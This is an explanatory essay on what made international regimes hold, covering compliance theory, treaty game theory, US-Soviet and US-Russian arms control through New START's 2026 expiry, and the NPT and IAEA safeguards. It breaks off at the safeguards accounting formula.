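# International regimes for global risks, from nuclear proliferation to terrorist financing: what made them hold and what frontier AI governance can take from them

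## What an international regime is and what it means for one to hold

An international regime is a set of rules, institutions and shared expectations through which states manage a common problem. There are regimes for nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, bank capital, air safety and the gases that damage the ozone layer. Not all are based on a treaty. There is no world government, so with rare exceptions nobody can force a state to join a regime or to keep its promises once it has joined. Regimes therefore depend mostly on the states themselves and on what they expect of one another.

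The usual academic definition is a little finer. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, divided a regime into four parts: principles (beliefs about how the world works and what is right), norms (general rights and obligations), rules (specific orders and prohibitions) and procedures for making collective decisions. These distinctions help show whether a violation only weakens a regime or challenges its norms. A government that secretly bugs a foreign embassy weakens the regime that protects diplomats but does not challenge its norm. When groups with the Iranian government's approval seized American diplomats, they attacked the norm itself. Krasner also separated regimes from one-off bargains. On the view he reports, the limits that both sides kept to in the Korean War, such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries, were not a regime, because the two sides acted from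 short-term calculation and would have stopped when the calculation changed.

A treaty, one legal form a regime can take, is a written agreement between states under international law that binds those that ratify it. A treaty organisation is the standing body that states set up to run a treaty, with a staff, a budget and often some power to gather information, though how much varies. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai points out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has an organisation that carries out both routine and special inspections; other treaties have no inspectors at all. A soft-law body, which has no treaty to run, writes standards that have no legal force until governments copy them into national law. Two examples are the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and the Basel Committee, which sets minimum capital for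 banks.

Susan Strange, who contributed to the volume that Krasner introduced, doubted that the concept was useful. She argued that the arrangements people call regimes break down as soon as bargaining power or national interest shifts, so power and interest explain what states do without any need for the concept. Answering her requires evidence, beyond a long list of signatures, that states acted differently, and faced less danger, than they would have without the regime.

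### Three tests

A regime holds when its members stay in, mostly keep the rules, and face a lower risk than they would without it. A regime can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

According to *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), for example, the parties to the International Whaling Convention kept fully to the quotas its commission set, but the whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high. This example depends on honest catch reports, but the logic holds regardless, since members can comply fully with limits that are too loose to work. By contrast, members of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the warships of the main naval powers from 1923, broke its limits. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes the treaty as both the most ambitious arms control agreement of its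 kind and the one with the most cheating. The limit for a battle cruiser converted into an aircraft carrier was 33,000 tons, but two American carriers were closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The members still stayed in the treaty for more than a decade.

A regime can also fail to keep its members. *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* records that Canada left both the International Tropical Timber Organization and the UN desertification convention in 2013. We can't infer the state of forests or soils from those withdrawals alone. But enforcing compliance can reduce membership, because if the penalties for breaking the rules are heavy and there is no penalty for leaving, a state facing a penalty will leave. For this reason, Barrett (2008) argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of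 enforcement* that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance. He also thought the emission limits in the Kyoto Protocol were too generous. If so, even full membership and perfect compliance would not have reduced the risk enough.

The risk test matters most but is the hardest to apply, because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the regime, which nobody can observe. Pollution may fall after states sign a treaty, but it may have been falling already. Researchers usually use a rough substitute for the missing comparison, such as the level on the day of signing or the trend in the years before.

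### Three kinds of problem

How hard the tests are to pass depends a great deal on the problem that states are trying to solve.

Sometimes everyone wants a shared standard and only has to agree on one. Drivers do not much care which side of the road they use so long as everyone else uses the same side. The same is true of much of civil aviation. Pilots who cross borders need the same signals and procedures everywhere, and a state that invents its own mostly inconveniences itself. States may argue bitterly over whose standard to adopt, but once they agree, keeping to it is in each state's interest and little enforcement is needed.

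In other problems, countries are tempted to free-ride on each other's efforts. Each country pays for its own cuts in greenhouse gases, for example, while the whole world benefits. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Each party does better by shirking, whatever the others do, but if they all shirk, they end up worse off than if all had contributed.

For other dangers, the outcome depends on the weakest link. As long as smallpox circulated in one country, every other country had to keep vaccinating, so the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977, mattered as much as any before it. The remedy depends on why the link is weak. A poor country that cannot reach its villages needs money and vaccinators, which other countries have every reason to supply. A government that wants a nuclear weapon is much harder to deal with because it gains from being the exception, and help alone will not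 change its mind.

No regime can work where each state cares only about its lead over a rival, because one side's gain is then the other's loss and there is nothing to cooperate about. Krasner reports Robert Jervis's observation that security is closer to this situation than trade is, so security regimes are scarce.

### Why nobody joins, and what can tip them in

Most of the theory concerns free-riding. The economist Scott Barrett started from the fact that no third party can enforce an environmental treaty, so the treaty has to enforce itself. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* states the condition for this, which is that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In both models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994), such treaties achieve little. *A Theory of International Co-operation* adds that the number of countries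 that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, so that three may be too many in one case and 200 may be few in another. Discouragingly, though, cooperation among all the world's countries survives only when the gains from it are small.

States may stay out of a treaty even when all of them would be better off if everyone joined. Suppose joining costs each of ten states 6, and each state that joins produces a benefit of 1 for every one of the ten, itself included. If all ten join, each receives 10 and spends 6, leaving it 4 better off than with no treaty. But however many others join, a state that joins gets back only 1 of the 6 it spends, a net loss of 5, so no state joins.

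If each member now imposes a cost of 0.8 on every outsider, for instance by restricting trade, each outsider bears a total exclusion cost that grows with the number of members.

| Other states already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff outside, no exclusion cost | Payoff outside, exclusion cost of 0.8 per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 2 | 7 | 1.4 |
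| 9 | 4 | 9 | 1.8 |

A state that stays outside loses 0.8 for each member of the regime, while joining brings a net loss of 5. It stays out when six others have joined, because it loses only 4.8 outside, but joins when seven have, because staying out would then mean losing 5.6. The tipping point is therefore 5 ÷ 0.8 = 6.25 members.

The example is a simple case of the model in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019). The exclusion cost turns a prisoners' dilemma into something more like choosing which side of the road to drive on. There are now two stable outcomes, one where no state joins and one where all ten do. The second is better for every state but hard to reach, because a state that joins alone still ends up at −5, and a state that expects about half of the other nine to join does better by waiting.

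The remedy is a clause on entry into force. If the treaty takes effect only once seven states have ratified it, an early ratifier risks nothing, because its obligations begin only when the seventh state ratifies, and the other three then do better by joining than by staying out. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret two real agreements this way: the Montreal Protocol, which banned trade in ozone-depleting gases with non-parties, and the MARPOL agreement on oil pollution at sea, which gave coastal states reason to bar tankers that did not meet a new technical standard from their ports.

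Retaliation makes it harder for the treaty to attract members. If each outsider also lowers each member's payoff by 0.8, a state that joins seven others faces two hostile outsiders and ends up with 0.4, against 1.4 if it stays out. The treaty therefore needs eight members before another state wants to join. In Barrett and Dannenberg's general model, too, retaliation makes it more likely that linking the treaty to trade achieves nothing. They also ran the game in a laboratory. Groups tried the link less often when it needed enough votes to pass the tipping point than when a single player could impose it on everyone, but they succeeded more often and came out ahead overall.

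Although threats can matter a great deal in theory, most treaties contain few of them. States seem to comply anyway, and scholars have long disagreed about why.

### The argument over compliance

Chayes and Chayes hold that states generally tend to keep their treaties, for three reasons. Following a rule takes a bureaucracy less effort than weighing the pros and cons afresh each time. States consent to treaties and shape them over years of negotiation, so the text already reflects their interests. And governments, like people, feel some obligation to obey the law, as the care they take over drafting suggests. When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes think the cause is seldom deliberate defiance. The wording may be unclear, or the change may take time. The state may also lack the means. To cut sulphur dioxide by 30 percent, for example, a government has to change what power stations and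 motorists do, which takes laws, inspectors and money. For such lapses, Chayes and Chayes recommend help, clearer rules and more openness, and they consider punishment mostly irrelevant.

Downs and colleagues agree that compliance is high but reject the lesson drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who finds no more wrong notes at concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that the under-rehearsed orchestras may have switched to easier music. States choose their treaties in much the same way. She needed to measure the difficulty of the music. The equivalent for treaties, which Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

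Deeper agreements should need stronger enforcement, as a model of two countries that both start with tariffs of 100 percent shows. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5 percent survives if a country that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and need longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. Trade history fits the model reasonably well. Members of the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade used sanctions once. When governments agreed on much deeper cuts and created the World Trade Organization, they also made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objected. Some arms control agreements have been shallow. SALT II, the American-Soviet agreement of 1979, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

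Downs and colleagues admit that the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms made deep cuts with no provision for punishment. They reply that the cuts may be less deep than they look, because they are measured against a Soviet system that no longer exists. This is fair for the later agreements but weaker for the missile treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The reply also shows how much their measure of depth depends on a guess about what would have happened without a treaty.

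The two camps are closer on the value of compliance rates than they sound. Chayes and Chayes say that the tendency to comply is an assumption that no statistic could establish. They ask, for example, how one should score Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They also cite Robert Keohane's survey of two centuries of American foreign relations, which found only forty interesting cases where a commitment had become inconvenient and compliance was in serious doubt. They take this as a sign that defiance is rare, but it is equally consistent with the United States having seldom promised anything inconvenient. A treaty that bans what no member was doing has a perfect record from the day it enters into force, so one cannot tell from the record alone whether a treaty changed its members' behavior.

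States sign treaties that require what they already intended to do, or something close to it, so signatories would have behaved better than non-signatories even if the treaty had no effect. A demanding treaty with some violations may therefore have a more impressive record than an undemanding treaty with none. Statistical studies across many treaties try to correct for this selection problem, with mixed success.

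Scholars probably also study surviving regimes more than failed ones, because survivors have headquarters, annual reports and officials willing to give interviews, while a collapsed negotiation leaves some speeches and a draft. Features that the survivors share may have been just as common among the failures. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority, never came into force, so it has no compliance rate.

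## The United States and the Soviet Union: from the Baruch Plan to the end of New START

The Baruch Plan grew out of *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which five consultants wrote for the State Department in March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The report is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the board of consultants. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) doubted that inspectors could police nuclear plants that governments owned and ran. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make the explosive for a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what a government meant to do with it. The report's first principle was therefore to take "intrinsically dangerous" work out of national hands. An international authority would own all of it, from uranium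 mines to the enrichment plants that concentrate the kind of uranium a bomb needs (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented the American proposal to a new UN commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the authority, whose main attraction was that it made cheating easy to recognise. If only the authority may lawfully enrich uranium, anyone else who does so has broken the rules, whatever the purpose. Countries could still do most kinds of research and, to some extent, generate power under licence.

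Baruch added penalties for countries that broke the rules. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. The UN Charter let any of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto penalties, so he insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic weapons.

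Under Baruch's plan, governments would first have to agree on a system of control, put it into operation and set the penalties. The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over what it knew about making them. Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants had pointed out that sharing any of this knowledge could speed up a rival's bomb. Baruch gave no dates, so the American monopoly would last until the Americans were satisfied that control worked.

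Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. The American embassy in Moscow, in a telegram signed Smith, relayed his plan to ban making and using atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks. Gromyko wanted this done within three months, when only the United States had any stocks, and he left each government to punish violators on its own territory. In July he rejected the American plan outright. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which takes the Soviet side, stresses that the control body would decide by majority vote and that the United States could count on the majority. On 30 December the commission adopted Baruch's main principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan still needed approval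 from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further.

Historians disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. Some blame Baruch's terms, and *Time* reported that delegates were already calling the veto clause "unrealistic" in private. But the clause probably mattered less than the quarrel over it suggests, since no UN vote could have punished a great power without a war. Others think the Soviet leaders would have refused any terms. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* presents documents in which he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. American intentions were also in doubt. The United States exploded two bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll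 in July 1946, while the commission was meeting, and the Senate might never have ratified the plan.

The order of steps would have been a serious obstacle even for two sincere governments. The United States would not give up its bombs until it knew that nobody else could build one. To provide that assurance, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines, laboratories and factories to foreign inspectors while the Americans could still bomb whatever the inspectors found.

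### What had changed by 1972

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and for the next two decades the two governments argued over inspection and agreed on almost nothing that limited their arsenals. In 1955 President Eisenhower offered to let Soviet aircraft photograph American bases if American aircraft could do the same over the Soviet Union. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, dismissed the offer as spying. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range bombers than the Americans feared, and aerial photographs would have revealed both the shortage and the locations of targets for an American attack.

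In August 1960 an American aircraft caught a capsule of film that a Corona reconnaissance satellite had dropped from orbit. The pictures covered more Soviet territory than all previous U-2 spy plane flights combined. The Soviet Union soon had reconnaissance satellites too, and by the end of the decade analysts on each side could count the other's missile silos without entering the country or asking permission.

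The arsenals had also become comparable. The United States had led by several to one in the early 1960s. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles, while the United States had more bombers and warheads. Both kept missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, so neither could strike first and expect to escape retaliation. A small lead therefore gave little advantage, which made it easier for the two sides to bargain.

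In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side to defend only two areas against missiles, and from 1974 only one. Limiting defences could reduce danger because a country able to shoot down most of the missiles its enemy had left after a first strike might be tempted to strike first, and the enemy would build more missiles to be sure that some got through. The other, a five-year interim agreement, froze the number of missile launchers. The United States had 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600, counting those under construction.

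In both texts, each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", the diplomats' term for satellites, radars and listening posts. Each also promised not to deliberately hide weapons from them.

The freeze covered launchers because the two sides could count them. A silo takes months to dig and shows up clearly in satellite photographs, and a missile submarine spends a long time in the shipyard. Warheads are small enough to store almost anywhere, and satellite photographs don't show how many a missile carries. The freeze therefore didn't limit the most important development of the decade, which was putting several warheads on one missile and sending each to a different target. During the 1970s both sides roughly doubled or more than doubled their strategic warheads without needing more launchers.

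Negotiators found a partial workaround for this in SALT II, the 1979 agreement. Radars could follow test flights, so if either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type would count as carrying several. The Senate never approved the treaty, but later negotiators kept the idea of counting by type.

Satellites could detect violations, but detection did not always end them. In 1983 American analysts spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the Siberian interior. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward, because one in the interior could help to guide a missile defence. Soviet officials maintained for years that the radar tracked objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. The Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum for complaints set up under the 1972 agreements, was more successful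 with smaller disputes. Soviet delegates complained that the shelters American crews put over missile silos during construction hid the silos from satellites, and the United States made the shelters smaller.

### How inspectors got in

In 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. A complete ban is easier to verify than a limit, because finding one missile proves a violation without inspectors having to work out whether the total exceeds the number allowed.

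The treaty nevertheless brought in far more inspection than any earlier agreement between the two countries. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors checked the list, watched crews destroy the missiles and could return to listed sites at short notice, at first up to 20 times a year. American inspectors also lived outside a factory at Votkinsk in the Urals, where Soviet workers assembled a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25. Its first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so the inspectors checked what left the factory. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspections ended in 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect, but the ban had no end date.

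START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, extended these methods to long-range weapons. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, with the warheads counted mostly by missile type. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues describe in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) how inspectors monitored certain facilities around the clock and could examine any vehicle or container large enough to hold an item the treaty covered. The two sides also shared the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. START II would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, but it never took effect.

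| Agreement | In force | Main limits | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Two missile-defence areas each, then one | Satellites and radars |
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 | Freeze on missile launchers | Satellites and radars |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles of 500–5,500 km range | Satellites, shared data, inspections until 2001 |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | The same, plus flight-test data and factory monitoring |
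| Moscow Treaty (SORT) | 2003–2011 | 1,700–2,200 deployed warheads | No inspections of its own |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Satellites, shared data, up to 18 inspections a year |

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 missile launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that the treaty also allowed 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage sites and repair depots.

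Inspections depended on a shared record. Twice a year the two governments exchanged full lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, and when one moved to another base or left service, its owner notified the other side, usually within days. An inspector who found a missile whose identifier was not on the list, or was listed at another location, had evidence of a violation without knowing how many missiles the country had. By early 2023 the State Department had counted more than 25,000 notifications and 328 inspections.

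An inspection team gave at least 32 hours' notice of its arrival but named the base only after landing. The hosts then had to stop moving treaty items around the base. At a missile base, officers told the team how many warheads each missile carried. The team chose one missile, and the hosts opened its front end, keeping the warheads covered, so that the inspectors could count the covered objects. If the hosts said that an object was not a nuclear weapon, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

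Even a quota of one missile per visit can discourage cheating on a large scale. Suppose that a country with 500 missiles secretly adds warheads to 50 of them. An inspector who picks a missile at random has a 10 percent chance of finding an overloaded one. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, over ten inspections and about 88 percent over twenty. If the country overloads only five missiles, ten inspections would catch it less than 10 percent of the time, but the extra warheads would make little military difference. These figures are only a rough guide, because real inspectors choose a base first.

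Disputes went to a Bilateral Consultative Commission. Like its predecessor under START I, it decided by consensus, so it could clarify a rule or settle a technical problem but could not overrule either government. Russia complained there for years that it could not confirm that the United States had made some bombers and submarine launch tubes permanently unable to carry nuclear weapons.

Both countries met the limits by the deadline in February 2018. The table gives the totals they declared when the treaty took effect and at the deadline.

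| | Limit | US, 2011 | US, 2018 | Russia, 2011 | Russia, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,350 | 1,537 | 1,444 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 652 | 521 | 527 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 1,124 | 800 | 865 | 779 |

Russia was already below two of the three limits when the treaty took effect. New START therefore required rather little of Russia by the measure of depth that Downs and colleagues proposed, though it prevented a later build-up. The warhead figures understate both arsenals because they count each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and exclude stored warheads and short-range weapons. Much of the treaty's value came from what each side learned about the other, and both sides stopped receiving this information years before the limits ended.

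### The transparency-security trade-off

Agreements with this much inspection are unusual. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is monitoring. Two rivals that both arm often end up about where they began, but with less money, so both should prefer a deal in which neither arms. Monitoring such a deal has to reveal enough to show that the other side is complying, but the same information may help a rival plan an attack or prepare a defence. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

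In its simplest form, the argument has two thresholds. Let *a* be the least openness that would convince a rival and *b* the most that a state can allow without endangering itself. If *a* is greater than *b*, no deal is possible and both sides keep arming, even if both are sincere and would be better off with a deal. Satellites helped because they provided much of *a* without anyone's consent. The Soviet Union could not keep its silos secret by refusing to sign a treaty, so it gave up almost nothing by acknowledging in one that the Americans could see them.

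Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War of 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They calculate that these arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspectors even though it had destroyed most of its banned weapons. It had reason to fear that inspections would also show the United States how to find and attack Iraq's leaders.

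A weakness of this kind of evidence is that a government that doesn't want a deal can always say that inspections would endanger its security. Outsiders can't distinguish it from a government that wants a deal but considers the openness too dangerous. Private records help, though officials may also deceive themselves. The three cases are large and varied, but they cannot show how often the trade-off between openness and security, rather than ambition or domestic politics, was decisive elsewhere.

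The warhead count is an example of an inspection right that both sides accepted. Inspectors needed to know only how many warheads a missile carried, and covers over the warheads let them count without seeing how the warheads worked. Knowing that a missile carried three warheads rather than four did not help anyone destroy it, and satellites had already found the silos.

The United States turned down a much broader right to inspect in 1987. During the INF talks, its negotiators had demanded short-notice inspections of any suspicious site in the Soviet Union. The Soviet side unexpectedly accepted the principle and wanted the same access in return, including to private American factories and to bases in Europe. American military and intelligence officials did not want Soviet inspectors in their most secret buildings, and the United States withdrew the demand. Its official explanation was that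 a complete ban on the missiles needed less intrusive checking. That was true, but the decision also fits the trade-off, because the ban had reduced the openness needed and the Soviet reply had made clear how much access the United States would have to give in return for more.

The theory does not explain Gorbachev's decisions as well. Warheads were no easier to see in 1987 than in 1980, yet he allowed inspections that his predecessors had refused. He may have feared an American attack less and so had less to lose from openness. If so, the limit on what a state can safely reveal depends on what its leaders think of their rivals, and it can tighten again when relations deteriorate.

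### How the agreements ended

President George W. Bush wanted a defence against a few missiles from countries such as North Korea, which the ABM Treaty did not allow, so the United States left the treaty in June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which its parliament had linked to the survival of the ABM Treaty. The ABM Treaty was quite easy to verify, and it ended because one of its two members no longer wanted what it provided, not because of any problem with monitoring.

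The INF Treaty ended in a dispute that inspections might have narrowed, but these had stopped in 2001. From 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, beyond the permitted range. Russia denied it and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russia showed the 9M729's launch canister to foreign officers, but the Americans replied, reasonably, that no one could judge the missile's range by looking at its canister. The United States withdrew that August. American officials also disliked being bound by limits that did not apply to China, which had a large force of the kinds of missile the treaty banned.

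The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally barred American inspectors, saying that Western sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from travelling. The treaty's consultative commission, which might have dealt with that complaint, had last met in October 2021. In January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was violating the treaty, and in February Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation.

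Putin's stated reason for suspending New START is close to the transparency-security trade-off. According to PBS, he objected to American inspections of nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly wanted Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Two months earlier, Ukrainian drones had struck a base for Russian long-range bombers, and he accused the West of helping with such attacks. It is unclear how much weight to give this reason, since suspension was also a way to put pressure on Ukraine's supporters, but inspections of bomber bases do pose a greater risk to a country at war.

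In March 2023, a senior Russian diplomat announced that Moscow had stopped giving the United States information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). The United States withheld its own data in return and, as Wasil and colleagues note, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors in June. Both governments said they would stay within the numerical limits, but nobody could fully verify this. In January 2025, the State Department judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit during 2024 and may have gone slightly over it for part of the year, a question that inspections could have helped to answer.

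In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for one more year. Donald Trump called it a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that his government never formally replied. The treaty had already used its one permitted extension, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, objected that New START did not cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, which far outnumber those of the United States. He wanted a new approach that would also deal with China's growing arsenal.

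### Limits and talks in December 2026

No agreement now limits how many nuclear weapons the United States and Russia may have. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament in February that Russia would respect New START's central limits for as long as the United States did, as Liang reports. He expected the Americans to stay within them for the foreseeable future, but the United States did not commit to doing so, and DiNanno pointed out that the president could order reserve weapons into service. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that if the Americans began expanding their deployed force, Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could.

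Satellites still photograph silos, bomber bases and submarine ports, so either side would notice a large programme to build new launchers. They are much less useful for detecting extra warheads on existing missiles, which is how both countries could expand their arsenals fastest. In this respect the two sides are back where they were in the 1970s. New START's own ban on interfering with the other side's satellites expired with the treaty.

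Some older arrangements survive. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* lists an agreement to give notice of certain missile launches, and the centres in both countries that pass on urgent messages at any hour. On 11 September 2001, American officials used their centre to assure Moscow that the American alert was not directed at Russia. On the day New START expired, the two governments also agreed to restore high-level military contact. These measures reduce the chance of misunderstanding but do not limit weapons.

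Talks on new limits have not begun. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said that no dialogue was under way and that Russia saw no point in further proposals. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. Their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), repeats the line from the 1985 Reagan-Gorbachev summit that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no limits or timetable.

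The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States, with or without China, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). But he said the summit might bring detailed discussion closer. A week after the summit, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov confirmed that the three governments had not scheduled separate consultations on nuclear risks, according to Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026). He left their diplomats to arrange the next step.

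Adding China makes a deal harder. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. China wants the other two to make deep cuts before it accepts any limits. The United States and the Soviet Union reached their 1972 agreements after the Soviet Union had caught up, which China has not done. Equal ceilings would either let China build several times its current arsenal or require the United States and Russia to cut to a level that neither has offered.

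The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests a modest way around this problem: a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers each for the United States, Russia and China. The limit would barely constrain China, which is unlikely to exceed it even if it fills all its launchers, but without formal verification it could be unstable. China has also spent decades keeping its arsenal small and its details secret, and a country with fewer weapons is more vulnerable if a rival learns exactly where they are.

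## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear inspections

Through the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree to limit their arsenals, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. They drafted most of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and revised it in talks with countries without them. Governments began signing in July 1968, and the treaty took effect in 1970. It now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. The total includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, because the other parties have never settled whether it left lawfully.

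### The bargain of 1968

The treaty treats its members unequally. Under Article IX, a nuclear-weapon state is one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. No other country can qualify. South Africa, which had secretly built six bombs, dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991.

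In Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. In Article II, the other parties promise not to make or accept them. The preamble gives their shared motive, a belief that proliferation "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

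Article III puts all nuclear material in the countries without nuclear weapons under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments had set up in Vienna in 1957. It also forbids members to sell these countries nuclear material or specialised equipment unless the IAEA can inspect how they use it.

To encourage countries to join, Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment and knowledge. A country may therefore enrich uranium or separate plutonium as long as inspectors can watch, and can come within weeks of having bomb material without breaking a rule. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had proposed barring national governments from this work altogether. Article V offered the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which could be used to dig canals, for example, but no country ever took up the offer.

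Article VI commits members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and an end to the arms race. It sets no deadline, and India gave this imbalance as a reason for staying out. Article VII protects the right to set up regional nuclear-free zones, and Article VIII provides for a review conference every five years. Under Article X, a member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must tell the other members and the Security Council what those events are, but it does not need their agreement.

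Most countries without nuclear weapons still gained from the deal, because they feared their neighbours' bombs more than they wanted their own. Industrial countries such as West Germany, Italy and Japan were less sure and did not want to commit themselves forever, so the treaty initially ran for 25 years. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, after the nuclear states accepted disarmament principles and sponsored a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

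### How safeguards work

The IAEA's safeguards, which are separate from its reviews of reactor safety, are meant to detect a government taking nuclear material for a bomb early enough for other countries to respond. They are also meant to deter governments by making detection likely, but they cannot physically stop one that tries.

A country without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement and declares all its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors visit each plant to check that it matches the declared design. The plant's operator then records everything that enters or leaves, and the government sends the records to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. About once a year the operator measures everything on site, and inspectors count items, weigh containers and take samples to check the result.

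The central calculation is simple bookkeeping:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

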